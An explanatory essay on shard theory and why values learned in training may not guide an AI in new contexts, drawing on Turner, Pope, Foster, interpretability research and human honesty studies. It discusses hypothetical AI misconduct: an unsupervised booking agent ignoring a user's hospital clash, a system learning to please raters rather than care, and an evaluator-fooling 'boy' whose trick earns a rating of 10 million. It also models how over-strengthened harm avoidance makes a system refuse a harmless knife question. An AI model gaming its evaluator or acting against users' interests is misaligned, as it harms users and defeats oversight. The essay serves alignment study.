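# Why a value learned in one situation may not guide an AI in another

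## What it means for a trained system to have a value

Developers try to give AI systems values, such as honesty or concern for the user's interests, as well as skills. They do this mainly by training a system on examples, which cover fewer situations than the system will later face. Whether a value learned from those examples will still guide the system in other situations is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. The problem is hard even to state without saying what a value in a machine could be, and researchers disagree about that.

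In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed one account of values, which they called shard theory. In their view, a value is an influence on decisions that works in some situations and does nothing in others. They attribute this pattern to how the value formed during training.

### Training, policies and contexts

General-purpose AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, programmers train such a system by running an algorithm rather than writing its rules by hand. Whenever the network makes a mistake on an example, the algorithm changes the weights so that the network does a little better. After many such changes, the network detects patterns in its input that nobody programmed it to detect.

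Developers train a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a cruel letter as readily as a kind one. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and developers reward the ones they like and penalise the ones they do not, using human ratings or, for mathematics and code, automatic checks.

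All this training leaves behind a policy: the rule, stored in the weights, that turns what the system perceives and thinks into what it does next. For a language model one can be exact about it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the policy with a probability distribution over the next token, given the tokens that came before:

Pr(next token | prompt, tokens written so far)

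The term to the right of the bar is the context. For AI systems in general, the context is everything the policy responds to when it makes a decision, including the outside situation, the instructions and the system's own thoughts so far. Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and each line becomes input for the next. A model that has just written "nobody will check this" is therefore in a different context from a model that has not, even if the two received identical requests.

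Such differences do affect the values that models express. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) distinguishes the tendencies a language model acquired in training from the effects that the prompt's framing and the model's own reasoning have on them during use. Changing the prompt quickly shifted the model's expressed values towards the cues in the prompt, and reasoning changed them further. The values a model expresses may differ from those that guide its decisions, but the result still makes it hard to think of a model's values as a fixed list that applies equally in every situation.

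### From rewards to habits

It is natural to think that a reward tells a system what to want. Turner argued in 2022 that this gets reinforcement learning wrong, at least for a common family of methods. In the simplest of them the system takes an action *a* in a context *c* and receives a reward *R*, and the algorithm then changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | c)

Here π(a | c) is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that context, ∇ log π(a | c) is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest, and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. The reward *R* enters only as a multiplier. If *R* is large, the system becomes much more likely to do *a* in *c*; if *R* is negative, it becomes less likely to. The update strengthens or weakens the computations that produced the action, but nothing in the formula puts a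 desire for reward into the network.

In an example of Turner's, a person trains an AI by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a trash can. Each press leads to an update that strengthens the computations active just before it, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. The update doesn't strengthen a plan to get the button pressed, because no such plan was involved. Turner qualified this argument in 2025, acknowledging that a language model may have thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement learning because it has been pretrained on a vast amount of human writing. Training might well reinforce those thoughts, but we can only find out by experiment whether this happens.

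The algorithm applies the formula to compute the update at *c*, the context in which the action took place, but the network uses the same weights in every context. The update therefore changes behaviour in other contexts too, and changes it more in those the network processes similarly to *c*. This is why a learned value can affect behaviour in contexts outside its training examples, and why it may not carry over to every new one.

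Pope and Turner applied the same idea to people, treating the human brain as a reinforcement learner. They use "shard" for any influence on decisions that was formed by past reinforcement and is activated by particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short notice from the research centre CHAI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. The person ends up with a "friendship-shard", which inclines them to spend time with the friend again when the friend is nearby.

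Shards begin as very crude reflexes. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) gives the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto its tongue. The sugar triggers reward, which makes the baby more likely to reach when it sees a bright red disk in the middle of its visual field. This is closer to a reflex with a single trigger than to a value. But suppose the baby later cries at random and the crying brings a lollipop into view. The baby reaches for it, and the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching. The two computations are now linked, and together they respond to more situations than either did before. Over the years such links accumulate, until the person has large shards that draw on a detailed picture of the world and operate across much of life. On this account, a value starts as a habit in one situation and may become general, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees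 that it will. How far it spreads must depend in part on how varied the rewarded situations were.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI systems. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found that a network trained on mazes pursued several goals depending on context, which fits the theory. The overview's predictions are less confident for language models, which are trained mostly to predict text. Early readers complained that nobody had defined a shard precisely enough to say which neurons belong to it, or whether its membership changes over time. Others thought that the true parts of the theory restated older ideas about the brain in new vocabulary. These are fair complaints, but the question about AI values depends only on a modest part of the theory, that training can produce influences on decisions that operate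 only in some contexts, and one can accept this part while doubting the story about the baby.

### Valuing candy

A decision-influence is a part of the policy that makes some actions or plans more likely in some contexts, and a value is a decision-influence that favours a certain kind of outcome or conduct. Turner uses "value" in nearly this way. Someone who claims to value doing well at school is saying that, in a range of contexts, something in their decision-making favours actions that lead to learning, good grades and the like. Two students can share this value and still behave differently. One cares slightly more about grades and practises test-taking tricks, while the other cares slightly more about learning and forgets a quiz because of an absorbing physics book.

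Turner's most detailed example is candy. Imagine that a person's attachment to candy consists of a few thousand small rules, built up by tens of thousands of rewarding events over a lifetime. Three of them might be these:

1. If the centre of the visual field shows candy, grab it.
2. If hunger is above 50 and blood sugar is below 6, and the plan now in mind makes candy obtainable, set getting candy as a subgoal.
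3. If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

The numbers are arbitrary. The rule about blood sugar directs the person's general planning ability toward getting candy, rather than only triggering a movement, and the resulting plan may be as clever as the person is. A value made up of simple rules can therefore produce complex behaviour.

If the rule about salivating were deleted, the person would presumably go on buying and eating candy as before. One could instead keep the rule and change its trigger, so that it responds to the word "sweets" or starts at a hunger level of 14. One could also delete many other rules, or change how strongly they push. According to Turner, the person would probably still value candy after all these changes, because many different sets of rules amount to valuing candy, and it makes little sense to ask which set is the perfect one.

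Other changes do matter. Replacing the concept of candy with the concept of a flower throughout would produce a person who eats flowers when hungry. Turner also mentions the strength of the value and the range of contexts in which it has an effect. How often those contexts come up matters too. A person who never enters a situation that activates the candy rules will not eat much candy, however many rules there are.

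Economics and decision theory use a quite different notion of value. They describe an agent's preferences by a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, so any two outcomes can be compared. Maximising then means choosing the available outcome with the highest number. The candy rules assign no such numbers. The salivation rule takes a heard word and a hunger level as its input, not a future, so it cannot rank a future with ten pieces of candy against one with eleven. Turner therefore calls "maximise my candy value", read literally, a type error, which is the programming term for applying an operation to the wrong sort of object.

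Maximising some quantity connected with the value, such as the rate at which the brain's candy circuitry fires, would probably lead to something like an optical illusion, a stimulus that excites the circuitry but has little to do with obtaining candy. It would be odd to say that the person had wanted this all along. Turner grants that people who speak of maximising their values mostly mean, more loosely, that they want to do as well as possible by the things they care about, and on that reading the complaint is pedantic.

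Some people who accept shards think this contrast is too sharp. *Shard Theory: An Overview* presents shards as the form that a utility function takes in an agent of limited size. A complete ranking of possible worlds would never fit into a brain, so the brain holds a compressed version, split into a few pieces. If the pieces worked together perfectly, the person would act roughly like someone maximising a blend of them. When they work together badly, the person may alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. One participant in a later forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, goes further and expects AI systems to become maximisers by default as they grow more intelligent and better able to reflect. Even so, this participant thinks shard theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well. The dispute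 is therefore mainly about what future systems will become, and it bears on whether a more capable system would close the gaps in a value's coverage, for better or worse.

### Foster's remark

If a value consists of conditional rules, there can be situations that meet none of the conditions. A utility function still ranks the outcomes in an unfamiliar situation, though it may rank them badly. Turner did not find the gaps in conditional rules alarming, and argued that a value can be effective without being active everywhere. Charles Foster, who wrote the series of posts *Shard Theory* (2022) with Pope, Turner and Logan Smith, pointed out a drawback. In a comment that Turner printed as a footnote, he wrote that the point "isn't entirely on the side of robustness". Even if developers give an AI's decisions some influence in one context, that influence need not activate in another context to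 which they would like it to generalise.

Foster describes only a default, without estimating how often the influence will be missing or discussing the other ways a value can fail to show in a decision. The remark still applies to ordinary uses of AI, and care for a user's interests is a good example. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, calls for helpfulness that comes from caring about people, and for values that remain fundamentally stable from creative writing to technical work to difficult emotional conversations. Anthropic also concedes that its training methods "remain imperfect and imprecise", and reports that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects, so a learned influence may spread more or less widely than intended.

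Suppose a model has learned this care in chat, where it points out risks that users have missed in their plans. A user then gives it access to an email account, asks it to book the cheapest flight to a wedding, and goes to bed. One of the emails mentions a hospital appointment in the same week, and the cheapest ticket is non-refundable. If the user had discussed the trip with the model, it would very likely have mentioned the clash. But now it is working through web pages and forms, with nobody to advise and an instruction about price. If its care depends on the cues of a conversation, nothing prompts it to stop and ask, and it buys the ticket.

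## Five reasons a value may fail to show in a decision

The model that bought the non-refundable ticket acted as if it did not care about the user. Foster's remark offers one explanation, that the model's care depended on cues the errand lacked. At least four other explanations are possible. Each calls for a different fix, so a developer who guesses wrong may train the model for months without changing its behavior.

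On Turner's account, strength and breadth of activation both help keep a value important, and both are properties of the policy. Strength is how far the value shifts a decision when it is active, and breadth is the range of contexts in which it has any effect. Another factor, frequency of activation, is how often the system meets those contexts, so it also depends on what people use the system for. If a company moves a chatbot from answering questions to running errands overnight, a value tied to conversation will affect its decisions less often, even though the network's connections haven't changed.

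A value that is strong, broad and often active can still fail to protect the user, because the system may value the wrong thing or have its facts wrong.

### One ticket, five explanations

The model may never have learned to care about the user. When it pointed out a risk in a training conversation, the person rating the reply was usually pleased, so the same ratings would reward both caring and pleasing. The two tendencies produce the same behaviour as long as a warning is welcome. At night, with the user asleep, pleasing them means having a low price to report in the morning, so the model buys the cheapest ticket. Trained agents do sometimes learn a goal that only resembles the intended one. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied went to the cheese in some mazes, and in others to the corner where the cheese had been during training. To fix the problem, developers need examples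 in which pleasing and caring lead to different actions, such as a user who will resent a warning but needs it. More conversations of the old kind would continue to reward pleasing.

In Foster's case the model did learn the value, but the errand lacks the cue that triggers it. The evidence is that the model gives a warning when someone pastes the same emails, dates and fares into a conversation and asks whether to buy. Developers can restore the cue by instructing the model to consider, before every payment, what the user would want to know. This is easy to do, but it helps only in tasks where somebody remembered to add the instruction. Training the model on errands as well as conversations might activate the value in more contexts, and would be a more lasting fix if it worked.

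A reminder doesn't help a model whose concept of harm is too narrow. Such a model might check every step of the errand for harm to the user, and refuse to type the user's card number into a suspicious website. But it learned what harm is from examples of fraud, injury and insult. A ticket the user may be unable to use resembles none of these, so the model finds no harm however often it checks. Its concept is roughly right but leaves out some cases, whereas Turner's imaginary person who eats flowers has the wrong concept altogether. The model needs examples of ordinary losses that people would count as harm, such as missed appointments and wasted fares.

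In another version the model sees the problem. It may even note in its written reasoning that the user has a hospital appointment that week. It still buys the ticket, because the instruction about price and a general tendency to finish tasks together outweigh its care for the user. A person who knowingly does wrong under a deadline is in much the same position, and so perhaps is an AI system that condemns an act when asked but carries it out anyway. Teaching this model to recognise harm would not help, because it already does. Developers have to strengthen its care or ease the pressure, for instance by telling the model that it may leave the booking until morning.

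Finally, the model may hold the right value strongly but have the wrong facts. It misreads the year in the hospital's email, concludes that the appointment is over, and buys the cheapest ticket to save the user money. Access to the user's calendar would fix this. Training the value further wouldn't help and might make things worse, because a model that pushes harder for what it believes is the user's interest also pushes harder when it is mistaken.

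It can be hard to tell whether a system has a narrow concept or a false belief. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a closely related puzzle. The paper adopts three conditions for saying that an inner state of a system represents a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can be wrong. The third condition causes the puzzle. Suppose a network judges whether two pictures are the same and gets a single pair wrong. We could say that it has the concept of sameness and misrepresents this pair, or that it has a slightly different concept, with an exception for this pair, and applies it perfectly.

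The description with the exception fits the network's behaviour exactly, but Geiger and colleagues see reasons to prefer the simpler one. It may predict more, and it makes particular sense if the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it. This suggests testing the ticket decision by showing the model the right date. A model that misread the year should then change its decision, while a model with a narrow concept of harm will buy the ticket again because it already had the dates right.

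### Adding influences up

A missing trigger and an outweighed value are especially easy to confuse, because in both cases the value exists and concerns the right thing but has too little effect. The calculation below shows how they can produce identical behaviour and how one might still tell them apart. It builds on a picture in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a forum post written during a training programme for alignment researchers. In this picture, each influence on a decision is inactive in most contexts. The active influences independently raise the scores of certain actions, and the network adds up the scores and converts the totals into probabilities. The post neither accepts nor rejects this picture, and recommends looking inside policy networks before speculating further. The formula below is also an illustration, not an established fact about how networks decide.

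In context *c*, the score of action *a* is

score(a, c) = Σᵢ gᵢ(c) · wᵢ(a)

The sum runs over all the influences. The activation gᵢ(c) ranges from 0, when influence *i* has no effect in the context, to 1, when it has its full effect. The weight wᵢ(a) is how strongly the influence pushes for action *a* when fully active. It summarises the influence's strength and is not one of the network's connection weights. A value has great breadth if its activation is well above zero in many contexts. Frequency is not in the formula because it concerns how often each context comes up.

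When there are only two actions, stopping and continuing, the usual way of turning scores into probabilities reduces to a logistic function of the difference *d* between the two scores:

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score(stop, c) − score(continue, c)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as stopping pulls ahead.

Suppose a harm-avoiding influence pushes for stopping with weight 3, and task pressure pushes for continuing. In a chat, the influence is fully active (activation 1) and the pressure is 1, so d = 1 × 3 − 1 = 2 and the system stops with probability 0.88. In an agentic task, where the system takes many steps with tools, the activation falls to 0.2 and the pressure rises to 2, so d = 0.2 × 3 − 2 = −1.4 and the probability falls to 0.20. A second system whose harm-avoiding influence is fully active under a pressure of 4.4 also has d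 = 3 − 4.4 = −1.4, so it stops just as often. Stopping rates alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether a system's value was weakly triggered or outweighed.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by removing the pressure, for example by lifting the deadline and making it acceptable to leave the task undone. If they could find the harm-avoiding influence inside the network, they could also disable it and see how much difference that made.

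| | Chat | Agentic task, weak trigger | Agentic task, strong pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of harm avoidance | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Pressure to continue | 1 | 2 | 4.4 |
| P(stop) | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P(stop) with the pressure removed | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| P(stop) with harm avoidance disabled | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Even with no pressure, the system with the weak trigger stops only 65 per cent of the time. Disabling its harm avoidance makes it stop only slightly less often, because little of that value's influence was reaching the decision. In the system under strong pressure, harm avoidance had a large influence even when the pressure outweighed it, and with harm avoidance disabled that system almost never stops.

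The formula also shows the side effects of choosing the wrong repair. Suppose developers strengthen harm avoidance to make the system with the weak trigger stop as often as it does in chat. They have to raise the weight from 3 to 20, because only a fifth of it takes effect in the agentic task, and the new weight applies in every other context too. A harmless question about sharpening kitchen knives, for example, activates harm avoidance at 0.1 against an inclination of 3 to answer. The system declines to answer it 6 per cent of the time at the old weight and 27 per cent at the new one. In the system where the value is outweighed, a weight of 6.4 is enough, and the figure for the knife question rises only to 9 per cent. Widening the trigger would work better for the system with the weak trigger. If activation in the agentic task rose from 0.2 to 1, that system would stop 73 per cent of the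 time, and its answers about knives would not change.

A system's average over all its work depends on how often each kind of situation arises. Suppose that 95 in every 100 risky situations arise in chat and the other 5 in agentic tasks with the weak trigger. The system then stops in 85 per cent of them. If the risky situations are later split equally between the two, the figure drops to 54 per cent, and a developer who watched only the average might wrongly conclude that the system's values had deteriorated.

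A narrow concept would also appear in the formula as low activation, so distinguishing it from a missing trigger requires a different test. One can vary the setting and the case separately, by presenting the clash with the hospital appointment in a chat and an obvious fraud during an errand. A model with a missing trigger should catch the clash but miss the fraud, and a model with a narrow concept should catch the fraud but miss the clash.

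These tests are reliable only if influences do not affect one another. Pressure might weaken the activation of the harm-avoiding influence, for instance by filling the system's reasoning, which is part of its context, with thoughts about the deadline. Lifting the deadline would then restore that activation as well. The system would stop 95 per cent of the time, the same result as if the value had been triggered strongly but outweighed. The formula also omits the system's default behaviour. Under the formula, a system with no active influence stops half the time, whereas a language model falls back on habits from pretraining.

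A model's written reasoning may help where the arithmetic is inconclusive. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* notes that chains of reasoning now give much more insight, though imperfect, into how models reason than was available when shard theory appeared. If the reasoning mentions the hospital appointment and the model still buys the ticket, a missing trigger is unlikely to be the reason. If the reasoning doesn't mention the appointment, that is weaker evidence that the trigger was missing, because a model need not write down everything that affects its decision.

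### Whether influences are more than a way of talking

Early readers of shard theory objected that one can divide almost any policy into influences after the fact. Even an agent that maximised a single utility function could be described as a list of fragments, each covering what it does in one kind of situation. For example, someone could credit a program that always buys the cheapest ticket with seven influences, each favouring cheap tickets on a different day of the week. This description would match every purchase the program makes, but it would add nothing useful to the rule that the program always buys the cheapest ticket.

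The additive formula has the same weakness. For any system whatever, one can calculate the logarithm of the odds of stopping in each context:

D(c) = ln [ P(stop) / (1 − P(stop)) ]

If activations need not lie between 0 and 1, the formula can reproduce the system's behaviour perfectly with a single influence of weight 1 and activation D(c). This works for every possible system, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the influence exists. Even if activations must lie between 0 and 1 and the weight is fixed at 3, we can conclude from a stopping rate of 0.20 only that three times the activation, minus the pressure, is about −1.4, and infinitely many pairs of activation and pressure satisfy that.

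*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* raises a similar worry about defining a shard as a set of computations that were useful for getting reward in the past. The post reports finding no falsifiable prediction in this definition for reinforcement learning agents, and remarks that "Definitions do not constitute theorems." The definition also leaves out some of what training strengthens. If an agent makes a useless movement just before an action that earns reward, the update will probably strengthen that movement too. The prediction that whatever came before a reward will become more likely does little more than restate the update rule, and the post considers it close to a tautology. The post adds that Turner himself has said that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake.

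The objection seems right about the general claim that AI systems consist of influences. It is much weaker against a particular claim, such as that a certain model's care is inactive when it fills in booking forms. That claim implies that a well-placed reminder will prevent the purchase, which someone can test by adding one. The claim that a program has a Monday influence can't be tested this way, because the program runs the same instructions every day and nobody can switch off its Monday influence while leaving the Tuesday influence running.

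Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked what it takes for a brain or a machine to run a program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a system's physical states only have to correspond, step by step, to the program's states, with few limits on the correspondence, then almost any object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues answer that the correspondence must also hold under intervention, so that changing a variable in the program and making the matching change in the system give matching results.

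In one study, a network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One natural way to do this is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that held the intermediate results. They then rotated the space of neuron activity, which amounts to reading particular combinations of neurons, and interventions on these combinations showed that the network did follow this procedure.

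The main question is how much translation to allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In one of the paper's tasks, a model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another and has to name the recipient. With a flexible enough translation, language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, matched an algorithm for this task perfectly. A researcher who used such a tool to search a model for a "care influence" could expect to find one whether or not the model cared about anything.

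Allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, blocks the trick. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that they do not always do so. They also found that simpler translations were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so a simple translation may be a sign that the match is real. It would also be sensible to run any search for a value on an untrained copy of the network, and to distrust the result if the value turns up there just as easily.

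*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets out stricter requirements for dividing a network and applies them to a small language model with 67 million weights. The method splits the weights into parts that add up to the whole network. Each part should be as simple as possible, and as few parts as possible should matter for any given input. Removing any combination of the parts that do not matter should leave the output nearly unchanged, so the method searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most. An inactive influence can then be defined as a part that one can delete in a given context with almost no effect on the output.

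Bushnaq and colleagues also used such a division to edit the model by hand, rewriting the part involved in predicting emotions, with predictable results. But the behaviours they trace in detail include closing brackets and choosing gendered words such as "his" and "her", which are very different from concern for a user's interests. Their method assumes that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, and they acknowledge in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. If a large model's care for users were spread through everything else it does, no method of this kind could separate it out, and we could call it "inactive" only on the basis of the model's behaviour.

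Behaviour can be enough to support the division if the division yields predictions that could have been wrong. Geiger and colleagues argue that disputes about how to describe a system are best explored by looking at generalisation and prediction, and the maze network provides a modest example. Someone who knew only that the network usually reached the cheese could predict that it always would, and would be right in 71.4 per cent of cases. Mini and colleagues based their predictions on three features of each maze and were right in 82.4 per cent of cases, which cut the errors by a little over a third.

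They also found that the straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the network had to choose between its two goals predicted the choice, even after they controlled for the number of steps. If the network always sought the cheese and was merely bad at long routes, only the number of steps should have mattered. This result favours the view that the sight of nearby cheese activates the pursuit of it. The prediction was still wrong in more than one maze in six. A comparable success for the ticket would be correctly predicting which of the five repairs will stop the purchase before trying all five.

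## Does a value have to be active in every situation?

Suppose the tests point to a missing trigger, so that the model's care for the user is strong in conversation but absent on errands. Turner thought developers needn't require that care to be active everywhere before anyone relies on the model. He argued in 2022 that people insist on values without gaps because they picture a system that picks whichever plan an evaluator would score highest. Such a system does need a faultless evaluator, but he argued that a system that holds the value itself doesn't. If it can also think about its own thinking, he expected it to tend to avoid situations in which the value lapses.

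### The mother and her two children

Turner illustrated the difference with a hypothetical mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school, and who can choose what he will care about. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well. At first nobody could tell which she had chosen, because the boy would do his homework either way.

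The boy who cares about his mother's judgement grows cleverer, and his mental model of how she judges grows more detailed. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans slightly higher if they take her son near the gym, so he works a little less and spends more time there. Turner then imagines that the boy becomes superhumanly intelligent. The boy discovers that if he scribbles certain signs on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of his mother gives a mark of 10 million, where good behaviour gets an 8 or a 9. He does this because he wants the highest mark. The boy who cares about hard work could discover the same trick, but he would have no use for it because scribbling isn't hard work.

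Statisticians call the underlying problem the optimiser's curse. The option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated, because errors in an option's favour make it more likely to be picked. Suppose all the options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 3 options is then overrated by 0.85 on average, the best-looking of 100 by 2.5, and the best-looking of a million by 4.9. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options, and Turner grants that the curse is mild in everyday life. Someone choosing between three research projects may pass over the best because they considered it in a bad mood, but this does no serious harm.

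Plans that fool the evaluator completely are more dangerous. If one plan in a million does so, a person who considers three plans will almost never meet one, but a search through ten million plans will almost certainly find at least one and choose it, because it scores highest. One can try to correct for the curse by trusting very high estimates less, but this relies on assumptions about how large the errors usually are, and a wide enough search will also find plans for which those assumptions fail.

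Turner concluded that when a powerful system optimizes for an evaluator's approval, the evaluator has to be right about every plan the system can come up with. Choosing a simpler goal doesn't help, because the system has the same reason to fool the evaluator whether it is rating diamond production, dog petting or a game of noughts and crosses. He took this as a sign that the problem lies in the design rather than the goals.

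His alternative is a system in which the value affects which plans it thinks of and which it keeps considering. Take an AI that values diamonds, a stock example in this literature because diamonds are easy to define. It could work on better ways of synthesising them. It could also simulate hostile superintelligences in great detail, one of which would convince it that running the simulation produces a fantastic number of diamonds. If it thought the second plan through, it would rate that plan above all others. But it can predict that doing so would leave it deceived and without diamonds, so it drops the idea because it values diamonds. It may still make mistakes by accident, but it has no motive to look for them.

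### What holding a value leaves unsolved

Turner wrote some of the objections himself, as lines for an imaginary Nate Soares. The real Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, a non-profit known for its pessimism about aligning powerful AI. The imaginary Soares suspects that Turner has only moved the hard part of the problem to a less obvious place. Turner asks him to point to the step where it comes back. Soares answers that a system becomes more intelligent by considering more options, which brings back the curse. Turner replies that a system that cares about diamonds doesn't want the sort of growth that would make it delude itself, for the same reason that its designers don't want it.

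This answers the worry that the AI wouldn't want to avoid being fooled, but it could still fail to foresee which thoughts will fool it, just as a careful person may read a persuasive pamphlet without knowing how it will affect them. Turner's imaginary critic concludes that the AI now has its own alignment problem with its successors. Turner agrees but thinks the AI would have advantages in solving it that people lack.

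The alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether an AI that values diamonds really differs from one that seeks high ratings. Turner had sketched a program for the diamond-valuing AI that starts from an empty plan, generates five changes at a time, keeps a change if the diamond value rates the result more highly, and stops when it finds no improvement. Shah thought this looked like a system searching for high ratings. Turner answered that the part that generates the changes matters as much as the part that rates them. If past rewards came from diamonds, the system will tend to generate plans about diamonds, whereas a system rewarded for high ratings will generate plans about the rater. He admitted that he had no satisfactory general definition of the distinction.

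Shah also asked how anyone would instil the right value in the first place. The mother might end up with a boy who values difficult things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Another participant imagined an AI whose concept of diamonds also covered "liemonds", which people don't count as diamonds. It would fill the universe with liemonds and see no mistake, because they fit its concept. In both cases the value itself is wrong, and a system that protected its values would not correct the error. In the case of the plane ticket, Turner's argument can excuse a model whose value wasn't triggered, but not one that only ever wanted to please or one whose concept of harm leaves out wasted fares.

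### The man and the holiday home

Turner's example of a missing trigger is a man who is kind and considerate except in one holiday home, where he becomes angry and abusive towards his wife. If he knows this and isn't already in the house, he will keep away from it and try to get rid of the influence. His kindness therefore protects his wife even though it isn't active in that house. Turner attached Foster's remark to this passage.

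In the story, the man's wife is safe because his kindness is active when he plans the holiday, he knows about the house in advance, and he can go somewhere else. If any one of these were not true, she would be in danger.

Suppose the couple are already at the house, and he decides each evening whether to stay another night. The kindness that would take them home is absent when he decides. The model buying the ticket is in much the same position if it makes all its decisions during the errand. A developer could change that by having the model discuss the errand with the user before starting. If its care is active in that discussion, it might write down that it should look for clashes before paying, and the note would stay in its context afterward.

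The man also presumably gained his knowledge by being abusive, so it came too late to prevent some of the harm. A language model that starts each task with no memory of the last one doesn't learn even in this way. It would have to predict its own lapses, or its developers would have to find them and tell it. Turner expects reflective systems to predict themselves fairly well, since their model of the world includes a model of their own thinking. That may be true of very capable systems, but the prediction is hardest in situations the system has never been in, which is where it matters most.

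Finally, the man can book a different house, whereas users generally choose what an AI works on. The model could refuse the errand or ask to leave the payment until morning, but only if its training and instructions allow it, and every refusal has a downside for the user. A company that deploys its model in thousands of new settings and trains it to finish what it starts removes most of the options the man has.

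### Honest in one room and not in the next

Turner and Pope based their account on humans, and Turner treats people as evidence that creatures with situational values can still care about one another reliably enough. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested how much children's honesty depends on the situation. They gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and published the first results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). Children could copy from an answer key when they marked their own papers, exaggerate their results in an athletic contest, or cheat in a party game. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations,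 rather than a single trait that a child has more or less of.

Their conclusion was probably too strong, because a single test is a poor measure of anyone. The standard formula for combining tests gives the reliability of *k* of them as

reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where *r* is the average correlation between two tests. With *r* at 0.23, nine tests together have a reliability of about 0.73. Some children really were more honest than others on the whole, and one could find out which by watching them often enough. But somebody who needs to know whether a child will cheat this afternoon, in a setting nobody has tried, gets little help from an average.

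Hartshorne and May's findings support Turner's description better than they support his reassurance. Ordinary children did have values with gaps. But the experimenters chose the situations, so the studies could not show whether a child tempted by answer keys would have avoided them if allowed to, and that avoidance is the part of the argument that needs evidence. People also live among parents, neighbours and police, whose outside influence makes many gaps tolerable.

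Walter Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright spent a summer recording how children at a camp behaved in several recurring situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive overall but in different situations, with one lashing out at teasing and taking warnings calmly, and the other doing the reverse. Many of these patterns held steady over the summer. Mischel and Shoda described personality partly as a profile of such patterns, each linking a situation to a behaviour.

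In terms of the additive formula, the activation of an influence varied between situations, but in a regular way. Because the gaps are regular, people can learn about them, which is what the man with the holiday home needs. However, the observers learned about them by watching the same children in the same situations for weeks, and a profile doesn't cover situations that haven't happened yet.

### Which values survive reflection

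The real Soares had raised a different worry earlier in the autumn of 2022. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how training might produce an AI that makes many diamonds. Trainers give the system increasingly difficult tasks, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving hard mazes. Each task ends near a diamond, and the system receives a reward. Turner offered this as a template, not a forecast. That December he added that the method was not meant to produce an agent that maximises diamonds, because he thinks it is extremely hard to get an agent that pursues only one quantity.

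Soares objected in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) that tasks requiring thought will reward many things besides an interest in diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He added that the interest in diamonds may turn out to be an interest in glittering things, in stones cut a certain way, or in being near diamonds. Turner agreed that the system would have other values, and that failing to form the diamond value properly was a primary way the plan could go wrong. But he asked why the system should care about glitter instead of diamonds, when it might care about both.

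Soares then considered what happens when such a system reflects on its values and tries to make them consistent. Many human values are active only in a narrow range of situations. Most people could not bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand others one by one, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this may conclude that they should care about people they can't see, or that they should care as little about people in front of them as about people on a map. The strength of a feeling is a poor guide to whether it will survive this reflection. For example, a person may loudly enjoy mocking political opponents and feel only faintly uneasy about it, yet the unease may be what survives.

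Turner replied that a system making decisions mainly based on diamonds will reject any change to its values that would lead to fewer diamonds. He thought the strength of an influence like the enjoyment of mockery was some evidence that it would survive, and that a value is most likely to disappear when it directly conflicts with other powerful values that are active in reflection. He added that such an influence has to be active in many situations and in reflection to last, and that being strong in one context is not enough.

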